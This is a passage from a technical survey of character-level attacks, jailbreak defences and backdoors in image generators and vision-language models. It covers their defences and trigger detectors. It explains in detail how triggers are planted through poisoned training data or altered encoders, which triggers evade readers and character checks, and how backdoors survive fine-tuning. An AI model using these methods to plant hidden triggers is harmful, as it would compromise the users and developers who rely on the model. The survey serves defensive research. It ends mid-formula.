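Replacing every lookalike letter with its Latin counterpart would harm people who write in other scripts. In "Москва", the Russian name of Moscow, only some letters look like Latin ones. Replacing those would leave a word that looks the same to its author but mixes two alphabets, so the encoder would receive the kind of corrupted text that the replacement was supposed to repair.

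A narrower rule replaces lookalike letters only in words that mix scripts. This repairs a Cyrillic letter in "cat" and leaves "Москва" unchanged. But it misses a Greek "A" at the start of "A city in bright sunshine", because that word is a single letter and so can't mix scripts. Checking the whole prompt for mixed scripts would catch the Greek letter but also flag an English prompt that contains a Greek name.

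The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of confusable characters meant for comparing strings, such as two account names, not for rewriting them. The list maps "m" to "rn" because the two look alike, so applying it to a prompt would turn "monkey" into "rnonkey".

#### Spelling correction

A basic spelling corrector replaces a typed string t with the word w that maximises

P(w) × P(t | w)

P(w) is how common the word is, and P(t | w) is how likely someone is to type t when they mean w. "Beautful" has one obvious correction. For "bll", which could be "ball", "bell" or "bull", the corrector picks the most common word. If that is "ball", "a red bll in a church tower" becomes a prompt about a ball. A corrector that uses the rest of the sentence would do better, but it would need more computation and could still be wrong.

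Correction also harms users whose names are not in the dictionary. The Vietnamese name "Anh" is one letter from "and", so a careless corrector could turn "a portrait of Anh" into "a portrait of and". A list of known names would help, but it would be least complete for names the corrector's developers rarely encounter. Showing the user the suggested correction avoids silent changes, but it lets an attacker decline the correction.

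Spelling correction was once seen as the most promising defence against character changes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report that their earlier work on Charmer easily broke such defences. This is unsurprising, because an adaptive search can run each candidate through the corrector and score the result, so it attacks the corrector along with the model.

### LEAF: training the encoder on its worst errors

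Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained CLIP's text encoder to tolerate altered text instead of trying to repair it. Their method, LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning), minimises

Σᵢ max ‖E(Tᵢ) − E′(Tᵢ′)‖² over all Tᵢ′ with d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ′) ≤ k and Tᵢ′ in C(Tᵢ)

As in homoglyph unlearning, E is the fixed original encoder and E′ is the copy being trained. C(Tᵢ) is the set of alterations of the caption Tᵢ that meet the semantic constraints, and d and k are again the edit distance and the budget. The maximum selects the edit that moves the embedding furthest from where it should be, and training then moves it back. Here too, the trained encoder can replace the original without retraining the rest of the generator.

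Homoglyph unlearning used a fixed list of five characters, but LEAF has to keep finding harmful edits as the encoder changes, so its search must be fast.

#### The two-step search

For each caption and each edit, the search does the following:

1. Pick 50 random positions, put a space in each one in turn, and keep the position where the space does the most damage.
2. Try 50 random characters in that position and keep the most damaging one.

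This takes 100 evaluations however long the caption is, so a graphics processor can search a whole batch at once. Charmer needs about 2,000 for a 40-character caption. In a comparison on a smaller CLIP model, the search took 3.2 seconds for 128 texts, against 118 seconds for the standard version of Charmer and 15 for its fastest version. Models trained with each method had almost the same accuracy on news texts with one chosen edit, at 59.8 per cent for LEAF and 60.2 for both versions of Charmer.

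The main training runs made 30 passes over 80,000 captions and allowed one edit per caption. If a candidate edit breaks the semantic constraint, the search discards it and keeps the original caption.

The constraint is meant to exclude edits that create new English words, but the published algorithm instead requires the edited text to have fewer English words than before. This excludes changing "bear" to "beer", because the number of words stays the same. It would still allow changing "a green house" to "a greenhouse", which reduces the count from three to two and describes a different building. The dictionary is also missing some words, so "grass" could become "grads" in the tests.

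#### What the constraint protects

The table shows how the choice of training edits affected ViT-L/14, the CLIP model whose text encoder Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses. All rows use an image encoder already trained to resist small pixel changes. ImageNet accuracy is the share of photographs the model matches to the right object name. AG-News accuracy is the share of news texts the model sorts into the right topic after one edit chosen with Charmer.

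| Edits used in training | ImageNet | AG-News, one edit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 44.5% |
| One random edit, with the constraint | 74.7% | 54.4% |
| One chosen edit, with the constraint | 72.6% | 63.2% |
| One chosen edit, without the constraint | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| Two chosen edits, without the constraint | 53.3% | 67.8% |

Without the constraint, ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7 to 65.5 per cent, although the photographs and the image encoder had not changed. CLIP compares each photograph with texts that name objects, and unconstrained training can teach the text encoder to give "a photo of a car" the same embedding as "a photo of a cat", which makes the names harder to tell apart. Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked ten ImageNet classes and found that the embeddings of the class names had moved closer together.

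Training on random edits alone gave about half of LEAF's improvement without lowering accuracy on ImageNet, so even simple exposure to typos is useful. Searched edits added another 9 points on news texts. Accuracy on unaltered news texts only fell from 78.7 to 78.0 per cent after LEAF, but a single chosen edit still lowered it by about 15 points.

Larger encoders also improved, although they started and ended lower. The AG-News figure rose from 37.5 to 53.3 per cent for ViT-H/14 and from 32.9 to 46.3 per cent for ViT-g/14.

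#### Image search and image generation

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran the image-search test described earlier on versions of CLIP with both a robust image encoder and a LEAF text encoder. They measured how often each model ranked the right picture first when an attacker tried to move each caption towards one of three unrelated texts.

| Model | No edits, standard and robust | One edit | Two edits |
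|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 49.1%, 48.7% | 37.3%, 45.1% | 30.7%, 40.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | 58.6%, 56.8% | 47.8%, 53.0% | 39.3%, 49.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | 60.6%, 56.0% | 47.9%, 52.3% | 37.5%, 48.7% |

The robust versions recovered roughly half or more of the performance lost to two edits. Performance on unaltered captions fell slightly for ViT-L/14 but by as much as 4.7 points for ViT-g/14. Because both the text and image encoders changed, some of that loss may come from the image encoder.

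To test image generation, the team put LEAF encoders into Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which has two CLIP text encoders. They searched separately for edits that damage the original encoders and the LEAF encoders, which makes the comparison fair. The scores are CLIPScores between the generated images and the original caption, multiplied by 100.

| Chosen edits | Original encoders | LEAF encoders |
|---|---|---|
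| 0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 28.3 | 29.4 |
| 2 | 24.7 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 22.5 |

With LEAF, three edits did as much damage as two had done before. An attacker therefore needs about one more edit, which also makes the altered text easier for a reader or a spell-checker to spot.

LEAF improved the embeddings much more than it improved the pictures. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, after one chosen edit, the cosine similarity between the original and altered embeddings was 0.56 with the standard encoder and 0.87 with LEAF, but the CLIPScore rose only from 27.5 to 28.0. One likely reason is that LEAF trains the single vector that summarises the text, while the image network uses the vectors of all the tokens. Training those vectors as well might protect the pictures better, but an inserted character can change the number of tokens, which makes it unclear which vectors should match.

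LEAF embeddings were also easier to turn back into text. An optimisation method recovered 46 per cent of a caption's words from the ViT-L/14 embedding with LEAF, compared with 34 per cent without it. This could help a filter such as GuardT2I, which relies on converting embeddings into text, but nobody has shown that the two work together.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that they trained the image and text encoders separately and did not test attacks that change the picture and the text together. They also note that they left out changes to whole tokens, such as synonym swaps, because these often alter the meaning. They trained only CLIP encoders, so the results don't show how well the method would work on the language models that many newer generators use.

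### What can be guaranteed?

LEAF's accuracies are upper limits, because a better search than Charmer might find more damaging edits. A certified guarantee gives a lower limit instead, by proving that no allowed edit can change the result.

The simplest way to prove that a model withstands altered wording is to test every allowed edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this for single edits to 100 news texts, to see how close their search came to the true worst case. Exhaustive testing is practical for one edit but not for three, because the 40-character caption from earlier has 7,776 possible single edits and about 78 billion combinations of three.

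#### Bounding all edits at once

Interval bound propagation checks all the allowed edits together instead of testing them one by one. It calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number inside the model could take under any of these edits. Suppose a classifier accepts a text if 2a − b is above 0, and the allowed edits keep a between 0.6 and 1.0 and b between 0.2 and 0.9. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, so no allowed edit can change the decision.

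Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used this technique in 2019 to verify text classifiers against symbol substitutions. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that this work allowed a character to change only into a neighbouring one on the keyboard, which keeps the ranges narrow. The method assumes that the worst value of a and the worst value of b can occur together, even if no single edit produces both. The resulting overestimate grows from layer to layer, so the method suits small, specially trained classifiers better than large text encoders.

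#### Voting over masked copies

Random masking offers a different kind of guarantee. A classifier labels many copies of a text, each with most of the words hidden, and the majority label becomes the final label. If an attacker replaces one word, only the labels of copies that show that word can change.

Suppose a filter labels copies of a ten-word prompt, each showing three random words, and the majority label decides the result. One replaced word appears in 30 per cent of the copies. If the filter labels more than 80 per cent of the copies "unsafe", more than half will keep that label after any one word is replaced. Two replaced words appear in 1 − (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 53 per cent, of the copies. An attacker who replaces two words could therefore change the result even if every copy was originally labelled "unsafe", so no guarantee is possible for two words.

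Showing fewer words makes the guarantee stronger but the votes less accurate. If each copy of a ten-word prompt shows only one word, two replacements affect 20 per cent of the votes, but a single random word such as "with" rarely reveals what the prompt describes. Longer texts allow a better compromise. With four visible words out of 40, two replacements affect 19 per cent of the copies, so a vote above 69 per cent is enough for the guarantee. The method therefore suits news texts better than image prompts, which averaged about ten words in Gao and colleagues' collections.

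These guarantees also apply to labels rather than generated pictures. They could cover a prompt filter, which has only two possible answers. For an image generator, researchers would first have to define how much a picture may change, then prove that every allowed edit to the prompt keeps the picture within that limit. *ProTIP*, the test of image generators mentioned earlier, makes a weaker claim about how likely a random typo is to change the output. A rare, damaging edit could still exist, and an attacker could search for it.

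### Removing tokens inside a vision-language model

None of these text defences can check words that appear in a picture given to a vision-language model. *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) therefore intervenes after the model has turned the picture and the question into vectors. The method is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give harmful answers despite its safety training.

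SafePTR adds a fixed instruction that asks for a safe answer, or an apology if the content is harmful. It then works in three steps:

1. At two fairly early layers (layers 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5), compare each token's vector v with the instruction's vector r, using the distance 1 − cos(v, r).
2. Remove the 10 per cent of image tokens and the 10 per cent of text tokens that are furthest from the instruction.
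3. After these layers, fill the gaps with vectors from a parallel run in which nothing was removed.

The third step gives the later layers a complete sequence again. The published formulas use the same symbol for the removed tokens in one place and the retained tokens in another, so it is unclear exactly which vectors come from which run.

The choice of layers came from an experiment in which Chen and colleagues removed the vectors of the harmful picture or text at different depths. Doing this in just two to four consecutive layers lowered the attack success rate from 67.3 to 4.2 per cent, but doing so in later layers helped much less.

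They also counted the tokens whose distance from the safety instruction exceeded a threshold. These made up 0.56 to 0.93 per cent of the tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and 1.25 to 1.66 per cent in DeepSeek-VL2. They conclude that less than 1 per cent of tokens cause the unsafe behaviour, although their figures for DeepSeek-VL2 are higher.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on this conclusion. They varied the share of tokens removed from LLaVA-1.5 and measured the attack success rate on two benchmarks, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. FigStep presents instructions as text in images, while MM-SafetyBench also uses generated images. MME is a general test of how well a model understands images.

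| Tokens removed | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MME score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 1,504 |
| 2.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% | 1,511 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 1,524 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1,538 |
| 40% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1,402 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 1,318 |

Removing the 2.5 per cent of tokens most distant from a safety instruction stopped fewer than a quarter of the attacks. It should have stopped most of them if about 0.6 per cent of the tokens carried the harmful content and distance identified them correctly. Either the harmful content is spread over more tokens, or distance is an imprecise way to find it. Some of the most distant tokens showed armed figures and smoke, but others belonged to the background.

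On the benchmarks, the defence cut the average success rate of attacks that relied mainly on the wording of the question from 52 to 1 per cent on LLaVA-1.5, from 58 to 6 per cent on MiniGPT-4 and from 73 to 2 per cent on DeepSeek-VL2. Putting the tokens back was necessary to keep the model useful. With removal alone, LLaVA-1.5's MME score fell to 1,428, but with both steps it was slightly higher than the unmodified model's.

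SafePTR always removes the same share of tokens, even from harmless questions. MME shows that ordinary performance survives this, but it doesn't test harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about a toy water gun. The method also needs access to the model's internal vectors, so outside developers couldn't use it on a closed model, though the model's operator could. The benchmarks are fixed collections of attacks, so they don't show how well SafePTR would hold up against an attacker who knew about it and searched for inputs whose tokens stay close to the safety instruction.

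## How are trigger tokens planted in a model?

In the attacks described so far, the attacker has to search a finished model for changes that happen to mislead it. An attacker who can alter the model or its training data can instead choose a harmless-looking token in advance and decide what it will make the model produce.

### What the attacker controls

Training an image generator is expensive, so most people download one, adapt a downloaded one or pay another company to train it. This gives attackers several ways in:

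- **Shared models.** An attacker alters a public model and uploads it, perhaps to a web address that looks like the original's.
- **Outsourced training.** A dishonest contractor plants the trigger while training a customer's model.
- **Shared data.** An attacker puts altered pictures and captions on web pages or into a public dataset, and waits for a developer to train on them.

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) assumes that users test a downloaded model before relying on it, for example by calculating its FID on ordinary prompts. The altered model therefore has to behave normally until the trigger appears. Users can't realistically test every possible trigger, because CLIP's vocabulary of 49,152 entries allows about 2.4 billion triggers of just two tokens.

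The trigger also has to get into a prompt. Attackers who want to use the hidden behaviour can type it themselves. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) point out in *Rickrolling the Artist* that attackers could also get it into other people's prompts by offering a tool that claims to improve prompts but inserts the trigger. If the trigger is a common word, users will eventually type it themselves.

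### The two-part objective

Most of these attacks minimise a sum of this form:

L = L_utility + β L_backdoor

- L_backdoor is high if a prompt with the trigger doesn't lead to the attacker's target.
- L_utility is high if prompts without the trigger no longer lead to their usual results.
- β sets how much the backdoor counts.

Homoglyph unlearning has the same two parts, except that it moves altered prompts back to their normal meaning instead of to an attacker's target.

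### Links stored in the text encoder

Struppek and colleagues altered only the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Let E be the original encoder, E′ the altered one, z an ordinary prompt, h the trigger and z* the attacker's target prompt. With S again standing for cosine similarity, the two parts are:

L_backdoor = mean[−S(E(z*), E′(z ⊕ h))]

L_utility = mean[−S(E(z), E′(z))]

In one attack, the main trigger was a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one. In one example, a prompt about boats on a lake produced pictures of the singer Rick Astley. Another version keeps the prompt's subject and adds an attribute, such as a black-and-white style.

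The table shows the results of giving the backdoor more weight. Target similarity compares the embeddings of triggered prompts with that of the target prompt. Accuracy is the share of photographs that CLIP matches to the right object name.

| Setting | Target similarity | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 0.22 | 69.8% | 17.1 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.89 | 69.2% | 17.5 |
| β = 5 | 0.90 | 65.8% | 16.4 |
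| β = 10 | 0.76 | 8.8% | 140.9 |
| Backdoor term only | 0.99 | 2.2% | 155.5 |

Without the utility term, the link was almost perfect but the encoder was useless for anything else. At β = 0.1, the link was strong and ordinary prompts worked about as well as before. At β = 5, accuracy fell by four points but FID was better than the original encoder's, so a user who tested only FID would have missed the damage.

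With the trigger present, the pictures matched the target prompt as well as pictures an unaltered generator made from that prompt (CLIP similarities of 30.8 and 30.3, multiplied by 100). Struppek and colleagues don't give a success rate. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* repeats the attack with two lookalikes of "o" and reports a 100 per cent success rate for both, where success means that a CLIP model assigns the picture to the target's class.

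In some of Struppek and colleagues' examples, the attack left part of the original subject in place until they replaced more than one letter. The version that adds an attribute sometimes failed on celebrities, whose appearance is hard to change.

One encoder can hold many triggers. Struppek and colleagues planted 32, each tied to a different prompt, and accuracy on photographs fell only slightly, though the links between triggers and prompts became weaker. A poisoned encoder can also affect any system that uses it, as they showed by putting this one into an image-search system without further changes. When they searched for "A boat on a lake, oil painting" with different lookalike letters swapped in, the system returned pictures that matched each letter's hidden target.

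Struppek and colleagues also used the method for protection, treating words for unwanted content as triggers and training the encoder to ignore them. This suppressed the content when the prompt named it, but other words could still imply it.

### Links stored in the image network

An image generator can contain a backdoor even if its text encoder is clean. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes BadT2I, an attack that alters the network that removes noise in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but leaves the text encoder unchanged. The trigger is a zero-width space at the start of the prompt, which is invisible on the screen but still reaches the encoder.

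The attack comes in three versions, which add a small picture to the top left-hand corner, replace one object with another, or change the style. To turn dogs into cats, for example, the backdoor part of the objective is

mean ‖ε′(x, trigger + "a dog") − ε(x, "a cat")‖²

Here x is a noisy image, ε is the original network's noise estimate and ε′ is the altered network's. When a dog prompt contains the trigger, the altered network learns to remove noise from the image as the original would for a cat prompt. The utility part keeps ε′ close to ε when the trigger is absent.

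| Target | Attack success rate | FID on ordinary prompts (12.97 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture in the corner (three tested) | 88.5–98.8% | 13.00–13.44 |
| Replaced object (two tested) | 65.8–73.0% | 12.75–12.95 |
| Added style (three tested) | 60.1–75.7% | 13.16–13.25 |

Zhai and colleagues found that fixed pixels were the easiest target and that the network learned them in a quarter of the training steps the other targets needed.

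The object version learned more than a link between two words, since a triggered prompt about a "puppy" produced a kitten even though "puppy" did not appear in the altered training captions. Heat maps like those of Tang and colleagues showed that the trigger's attention in the object version went to the features that distinguish a cat from a dog, such as the nose, whiskers and ears. In the style version, it spread over the whole picture.

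Many users adapt a downloaded model to their own pictures, but a backdoor can survive this further training. Zhai and colleagues trained a poisoned model on ordinary data for another 10,000 steps, and triggered prompts still produced the corner picture with little error. Training with the trigger at the start of ordinary captions removed the backdoor quickly, but this requires knowing both the trigger and its position. When they put the trigger at random positions instead, the backdoor weakened more slowly.

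#### How much the trigger must change the embedding

VillanDiffusion also alters the image network of Stable Diffusion 1.4, but its trigger is a word or phrase added to the caption, and its target is one fixed picture. Chou and colleagues trained the network on ordinary picture-caption pairs and on pairs that match a triggered caption with the target picture. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* reproduced the attack with a picture of a cat as the target. The phrase "latte coffee" succeeded 99 per cent of the time and the invented word "mignneko" 100 per cent.

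When Chou and colleagues used a collection of captioned faces, FID on ordinary prompts improved slightly after the attack, but it did not improve when they used a collection of only 833 Pokémon pictures.

They also tested ten triggers to find out why some work better than others. For each one, they measured

caption similarity = cos(E(p), E(p ⊕ g))

where p is a caption, g is the trigger and E is the unaltered text encoder. If the trigger hardly moves the embedding, the image network receives almost the same input with and without it. It then can't learn to treat the two captions differently, and the target picture appears about equally often for both. "Mignneko" moved the embedding a long way in both collections and worked well in both. "Anonymous" moved it a long way in the face captions but not in the Pokémon captions, and the attack worked only on the faces.

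With an unaltered encoder, a trigger therefore needs to look like a small change to a reader but cause a large change in the encoder's output. Rickrolling avoids this constraint by training the encoder itself to separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones.

### Links stored in cross-attention weights

The learned matrices that give cross-attention its keys and values offer a narrower place to store the link. Let W be one of these matrices, W′ its altered version and e(w) the embedding of a word w. To make a trigger act like another word, the altered matrix needs to satisfy

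W′e(trigger) ≈ We(target), and W′e ≈ We for the embeddings e of other tokens

These are the same two aims as before, applied to a matrix instead of a whole network. The text encoder still produces its usual embeddings, but cross-attention handles the trigger's embedding as if it belonged to the target. The aims can conflict because a matrix gives similar results for similar vectors, so an edit for one word will also affect words with similar embeddings.

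Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe EvilEdit in *BlackMirror* as an attack of this kind, which modifies cross-attention to replace one object with another. The rest of the picture still follows the prompt, so the replacement has little effect on how well the picture matches the prompt overall. When Li and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between prompts and pictures, the scores for EvilEdit overlapped heavily with those for ordinary pictures. VillanDiffusion was easy to distinguish from ordinary pictures because it replaces the whole picture.

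### Links stored in a personalised concept

Textual Inversion teaches a generator a new concept, such as the user's own dog, by using a few pictures to learn an embedding for a word that stands for the concept. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an attacker could misuse such methods by supplying pictures that don't match the word.

In a harmless example from *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, the attack tied four pictures of chow chow dogs to the phrase "beautiful car" in one test and to the made-up token "[V]" in another. Both triggers succeeded 100 per cent of the time. The attack moved "beautiful car" in the embedding space from near phrases such as "beautiful automobile" to near "chow chow".

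The effect on ordinary prompts is less clear. The same tests gave FID values of 38.0 and 41.9 but did not include the unaltered generator, so these values have no baseline. The FID values in Zhai and colleagues' study can't serve as one because they come from different captions.

The published success rates were also measured in different ways. Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for each of their attacks, while the reproductions used CLIP. Rates of 100 per cent for a chow chow and 73 per cent for a replaced motorbike therefore don't show that one method is stronger.

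All these measured results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Struppek and colleagues expect other encoders to be similarly vulnerable but did not test any. For a generator such as FLUX.2, an attacker would need to alter a much larger encoder or train the image network to react to that encoder's embeddings.

### What a reader sees

The triggers differ in how easily a person would notice them and how likely they are to appear by accident. The last column gives expectations, not measurements.

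| Trigger | Example | What a reader sees | Where it may appear by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | A Cyrillic "o" | Normal spelling | Prompts in Russian |
| Invisible character | A zero-width space | Nothing | Text copied from a web page |
| Rare string | "mignneko", "[V]" | An odd word | Almost nowhere |
| Common word or phrase | "latte coffee", "beautiful car" | Normal words | Ordinary prompts |

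Readers can't spot a homoglyph or a zero-width space, but a program can find either by checking character codes. A rare string passes that check because it uses normal characters, but it looks strange to a reader. Common words pass the check and look normal, though people who don't know about the trigger may set it off by accident and report the odd pictures.

Parts of a common phrase can also activate the backdoor. When Zhai and colleagues used "I love diffusion" as a trigger, the corner picture also appeared for prompts with only some of these words. To prevent this, they added partial and misplaced triggers to the ordinary prompts in the utility term. In their examples, the corner picture then appeared only when the whole phrase stood at the start. They did not measure the false trigger rate, which is the share of prompts that wrongly activate the backdoor, but the examples show that the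 utility term protects mainly the kinds of prompt it includes.

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Token by Token, Compromised*, compared homoglyphs with common words as triggers. They tied a Greek "o" and words such as "smart" and "proud" to the same visual targets in two models that generate pictures token by token. On average, the target appeared in 57.8 per cent of pictures when the prompt contained the homoglyph and 52.5 per cent when it contained one of the words.

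Most of that gap came from the tests that altered the model directly, where the averages were 55 and 46 per cent. In the tests that altered only training data, the averages were 61 and 59 per cent, so using a common word weakened the attack only slightly. Without the trigger, the target appeared in at most 3.2 per cent of pictures.

### Triggers inside pictures

A planted trigger can also be part of a picture. According to Struppek and colleagues, Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis demonstrated this for CLIP by pairing pictures that contained a trigger with chosen captions in the training data. If many different pictures share a small mark and the same caption, the image encoder can learn to place any picture with that mark near that caption.

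The experiment required training CLIP from scratch, which takes hundreds of GPU hours, while Rickrolling alters a finished encoder in minutes. In a real attack on training data, however, the developer would do the training, and the attacker would only need to supply the data.

*BadToken* carries the idea over to vision-language models. Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BadToken*, used a small logo in the corner of a picture to change tokens in the model's answer. The attack has two forms:

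- **Substitution** replaces one word with another, such as "dog" with "cat". If the normal answer doesn't contain "dog", the answer stays the same.
- **Addition** leaves the normal answer in place and attaches a fixed text, such as a web address.

Earlier attacks often produced the same text for every triggered picture, which a user could easily notice. A description with one wrong noun looks much more normal, but the error can still matter. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a driving system that describes a red traffic light as green.

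The objective again has a backdoor part and a utility part, plus a term that keeps the image features of ordinary pictures close to their original values. The backdoor part also includes triggered pictures whose answers don't contain the word to be replaced, so that the model learns not to change those answers.

| LLaVA's task | Substitution | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 97.4% | 99.6% |
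| Answering a question about a picture | 65.2% | 28.2% |

These success rates are averages over five targets, with 100 test pictures for each task. Addition did worse on questions because adding a long text to a short answer departs further from what the model would normally write. Ordinary pictures set off the backdoor at most 4 per cent of the time. Descriptions of ordinary pictures overlapped with reference texts almost as much as before.

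The utility part was again essential. When Yuan and colleagues gave it no weight, the model replaced "dog" with "cat" in 90 per cent of its answers about ordinary dog pictures, compared with 1 per cent under the normal settings. Training the image encoder was also important. Substitution succeeded 98 per cent of the time when training could change the encoder, but only 26 per cent when it could not.

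Yuan and colleagues trained the poisoned model further on 1,000 clean examples. The addition attack's success rate fell quickly, but the substitution attack still succeeded about 90 per cent of the time after five passes through the data.

### One token stream for text and images

Some newer models generate both text and images as tokens in a single sequence. Each new token depends on those before it, including image tokens the model has just produced. Braun and colleagues used this to plant a chain they call ToBAC, in which a word in the user's request leads to an altered picture, which then leads to altered text. In one example, a request containing "tasty" produces a picture with a fast-food logo, followed by text that promotes a link.

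One of the two tested ways to plant the chain is to poison the training data. Some training pairs link the trigger word to pictures containing the target symbol, and others link those pictures to the attacker's text. No pair needs to link the word directly to the text, because the model connects them when it generates a picture and continues from it.

In the other version, the attacker alters the model directly, using an objective with two parts. The first part, the hook, makes the model respond to a trigger prompt with image-token probabilities that match those an unaltered copy gives for a prompt naming the target. The second part, the link, raises the probability of the attacker's text after a picture of the target. Both parts include ordinary examples to preserve normal behaviour.

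For two models, Liquid and Janus-Pro, the table shows how often the picture and the text both contained the target. Each rate comes from 1,000 prompts.

| Method | Trigger and target | Liquid | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered data | "proud", rainbow flag | 48.4% | 90.3% |
| Altered data | "freedom", anarchy symbol | 57.2% | 78.8% |
| Altered data | "smart", pear logo | 28.3% | 20.3% |
| Altered model | "proud", rainbow flag | 57.8% | 35.0% |
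| Altered model | "cool", smoking | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Altered model | "tasty", fast-food logo | 43.3% | 41.1% |

The same prompts did not produce the target without the trigger. Image quality hardly changed, but directly altering Liquid lowered its score on POPE, which tests how well a model recognises objects in a picture, from 79.3 to between 74.4 and 75.6. Janus-Pro lost at most 3.2 points on any test. Braun and colleagues think Liquid's performance fell more because it uses the same decoder for text and images, whereas Janus-Pro keeps image generation and image understanding more separate.

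Braun and colleagues poisoned 1 per cent of the training examples in their data-poisoning tests. In the image-only tests, where they adapted models that were already trained, this was 100 out of 10,000 examples. The result is therefore most relevant to developers who adapt a model with a small public dataset. One per cent of a collection as large as CLIP's would be 4 million pairs, and the tests don't show whether a much smaller share would work at that scale.

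Braun and colleagues tested whether the chain was necessary. When they linked "proud" directly to the attacker's text instead, joint success under data poisoning fell from 48.4 to 14.8 per cent on Liquid and from 90.3 to 22.7 per cent on Janus-Pro. A likely reason is that the model generates a whole picture before the text, which leaves the trigger word far back in the sequence. With the chain, the altered picture comes immediately before the text and acts as a new trigger.

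Linking the attacker's text to unrelated pictures made the backdoor appear more often than the direct link did, but it also appeared on 4 to 21 per cent of ordinary prompts. For the directly altered Janus-Pro, this version had a higher rate than the chain (42.1 against 35.0 per cent), but it also had the highest rate on ordinary prompts.

Because the attack depends on the altered picture, developers who train on data they don't fully trust may be able to defend against it by using each pair of picture and text in both directions. The model is then trained to produce both the trigger prompt and the attacker's text from the same altered picture, and these two aims conflict. On Liquid, this lowered joint success from 48.4 to 0 per cent for "proud", from 57.2 to 2.4 per cent for "freedom" and from 28.3 to 7.8 per cent for "smart". The defence breaks the connection between picture and text but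 doesn't necessarily remove the altered pictures. It also can't help someone who downloads a finished model, because the attacker controlled the training.

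## How do detectors find planted triggers?

Someone who downloads a finished model can't undo its training, and there are too many possible triggers to test. Most detectors therefore check prompts one at a time while the model is in use. They calculate a score from something that a working backdoor tends to disturb, such as the attention weights, the noise estimates or the finished picture, and flag the prompt if the score passes a threshold. Defenders usually set the threshold using ordinary prompts, because they have no examples with the trigger.

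Researchers mostly test these detectors on equal numbers of triggered and ordinary prompts, and report two measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of prompts classified correctly. With equal numbers, it is the average of the detection rate and 1 minus the false-alarm rate. An accuracy of 90 per cent could therefore mean that the detector catches every trigger with 20 per cent false alarms, or 80 per cent of triggers with none.
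- **AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Three earlier tests

#### T2IShield: attention maps that become alike

In an ordinary prompt, different words affect different parts of the picture, so their attention maps differ. A trigger can make the other tokens' maps resemble its own, and T2IShield uses this similarity to detect it. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of T2IShield. One measures how much the maps have contracted overall, using the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The other analyses how the maps vary together, to catch subtler changes.

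A norm can measure how similar tokens' attention maps are. In a simplified example, two tokens spread their attention over two image regions as (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The average map is (0.5, 0.5), and each token's map differs from it by a norm of 0.57. If a trigger changes the maps to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.3), the norm falls to 0.07, and the detector would flag the input.

This works best when the trigger replaces the whole image. EvilEdit replaces only one object, so there is no reason for most of the maps to become alike.

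#### UFID: pictures that stay too similar

UFID needs no access to the model's internals. It makes several variants of the prompt, generates a picture from each and measures the similarity of every pair of pictures. It then combines the similarities into one density score and flags the prompt if the score is too high.

If the trigger always produces the same picture, as in VillanDiffusion, the variants hardly matter and the score is high. But if the trigger turns dogs into cats, the variants still produce different pictures, such as a cat on a beach and a cat on a sofa, so the score is lower. A memorised trigger would probably raise a false alarm, because it also produces nearly the same picture every time.

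#### NaviT2I: tokens that change too much

NaviT2I measures how each token affects the network's activations, the numbers that its artificial neurons produce. It works in four steps:

1. Run the start of the denoising process with the full prompt and record the activations.
2. Mask one token, run it again and measure how much the activations change. Repeat this for every token.
3. Adjust each change for how much masking the token altered the meaning of the prompt.
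4. Flag the prompt if one token's score stands out too far from the rest.

Step 3 helps separate triggers from ordinary nouns, which also have a strong influence. Suppose masking "cat" changes the activations by 6 and the meaning by 0.3, while masking an invisible character changes them by 5 and 0.05. Dividing the change in activations by the change in meaning gives 20 for "cat" and 100 for the invisible character. Testing tokens one by one works better for triggers that consist of a single word or character than for the semantic triggers of Chen and colleagues, which depend on a combination of meanings.

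*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared how much computation the detectors need. T2IShield needed 50 denoising steps per prompt, enough to generate one complete picture. UFID needed 200 to generate its four pictures, and NaviT2I needed only 7, though it needs more computation for longer prompts.

### Scaling cross-attention

T2IShield measures attention as it is, but a well-hidden trigger may leave it looking normal. Li and colleagues therefore disturb the attention on purpose and measure how the model responds. Their detector, SET, multiplies the attention scores by a factor λ before the softmax:

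R(λ) = softmax(λS) V

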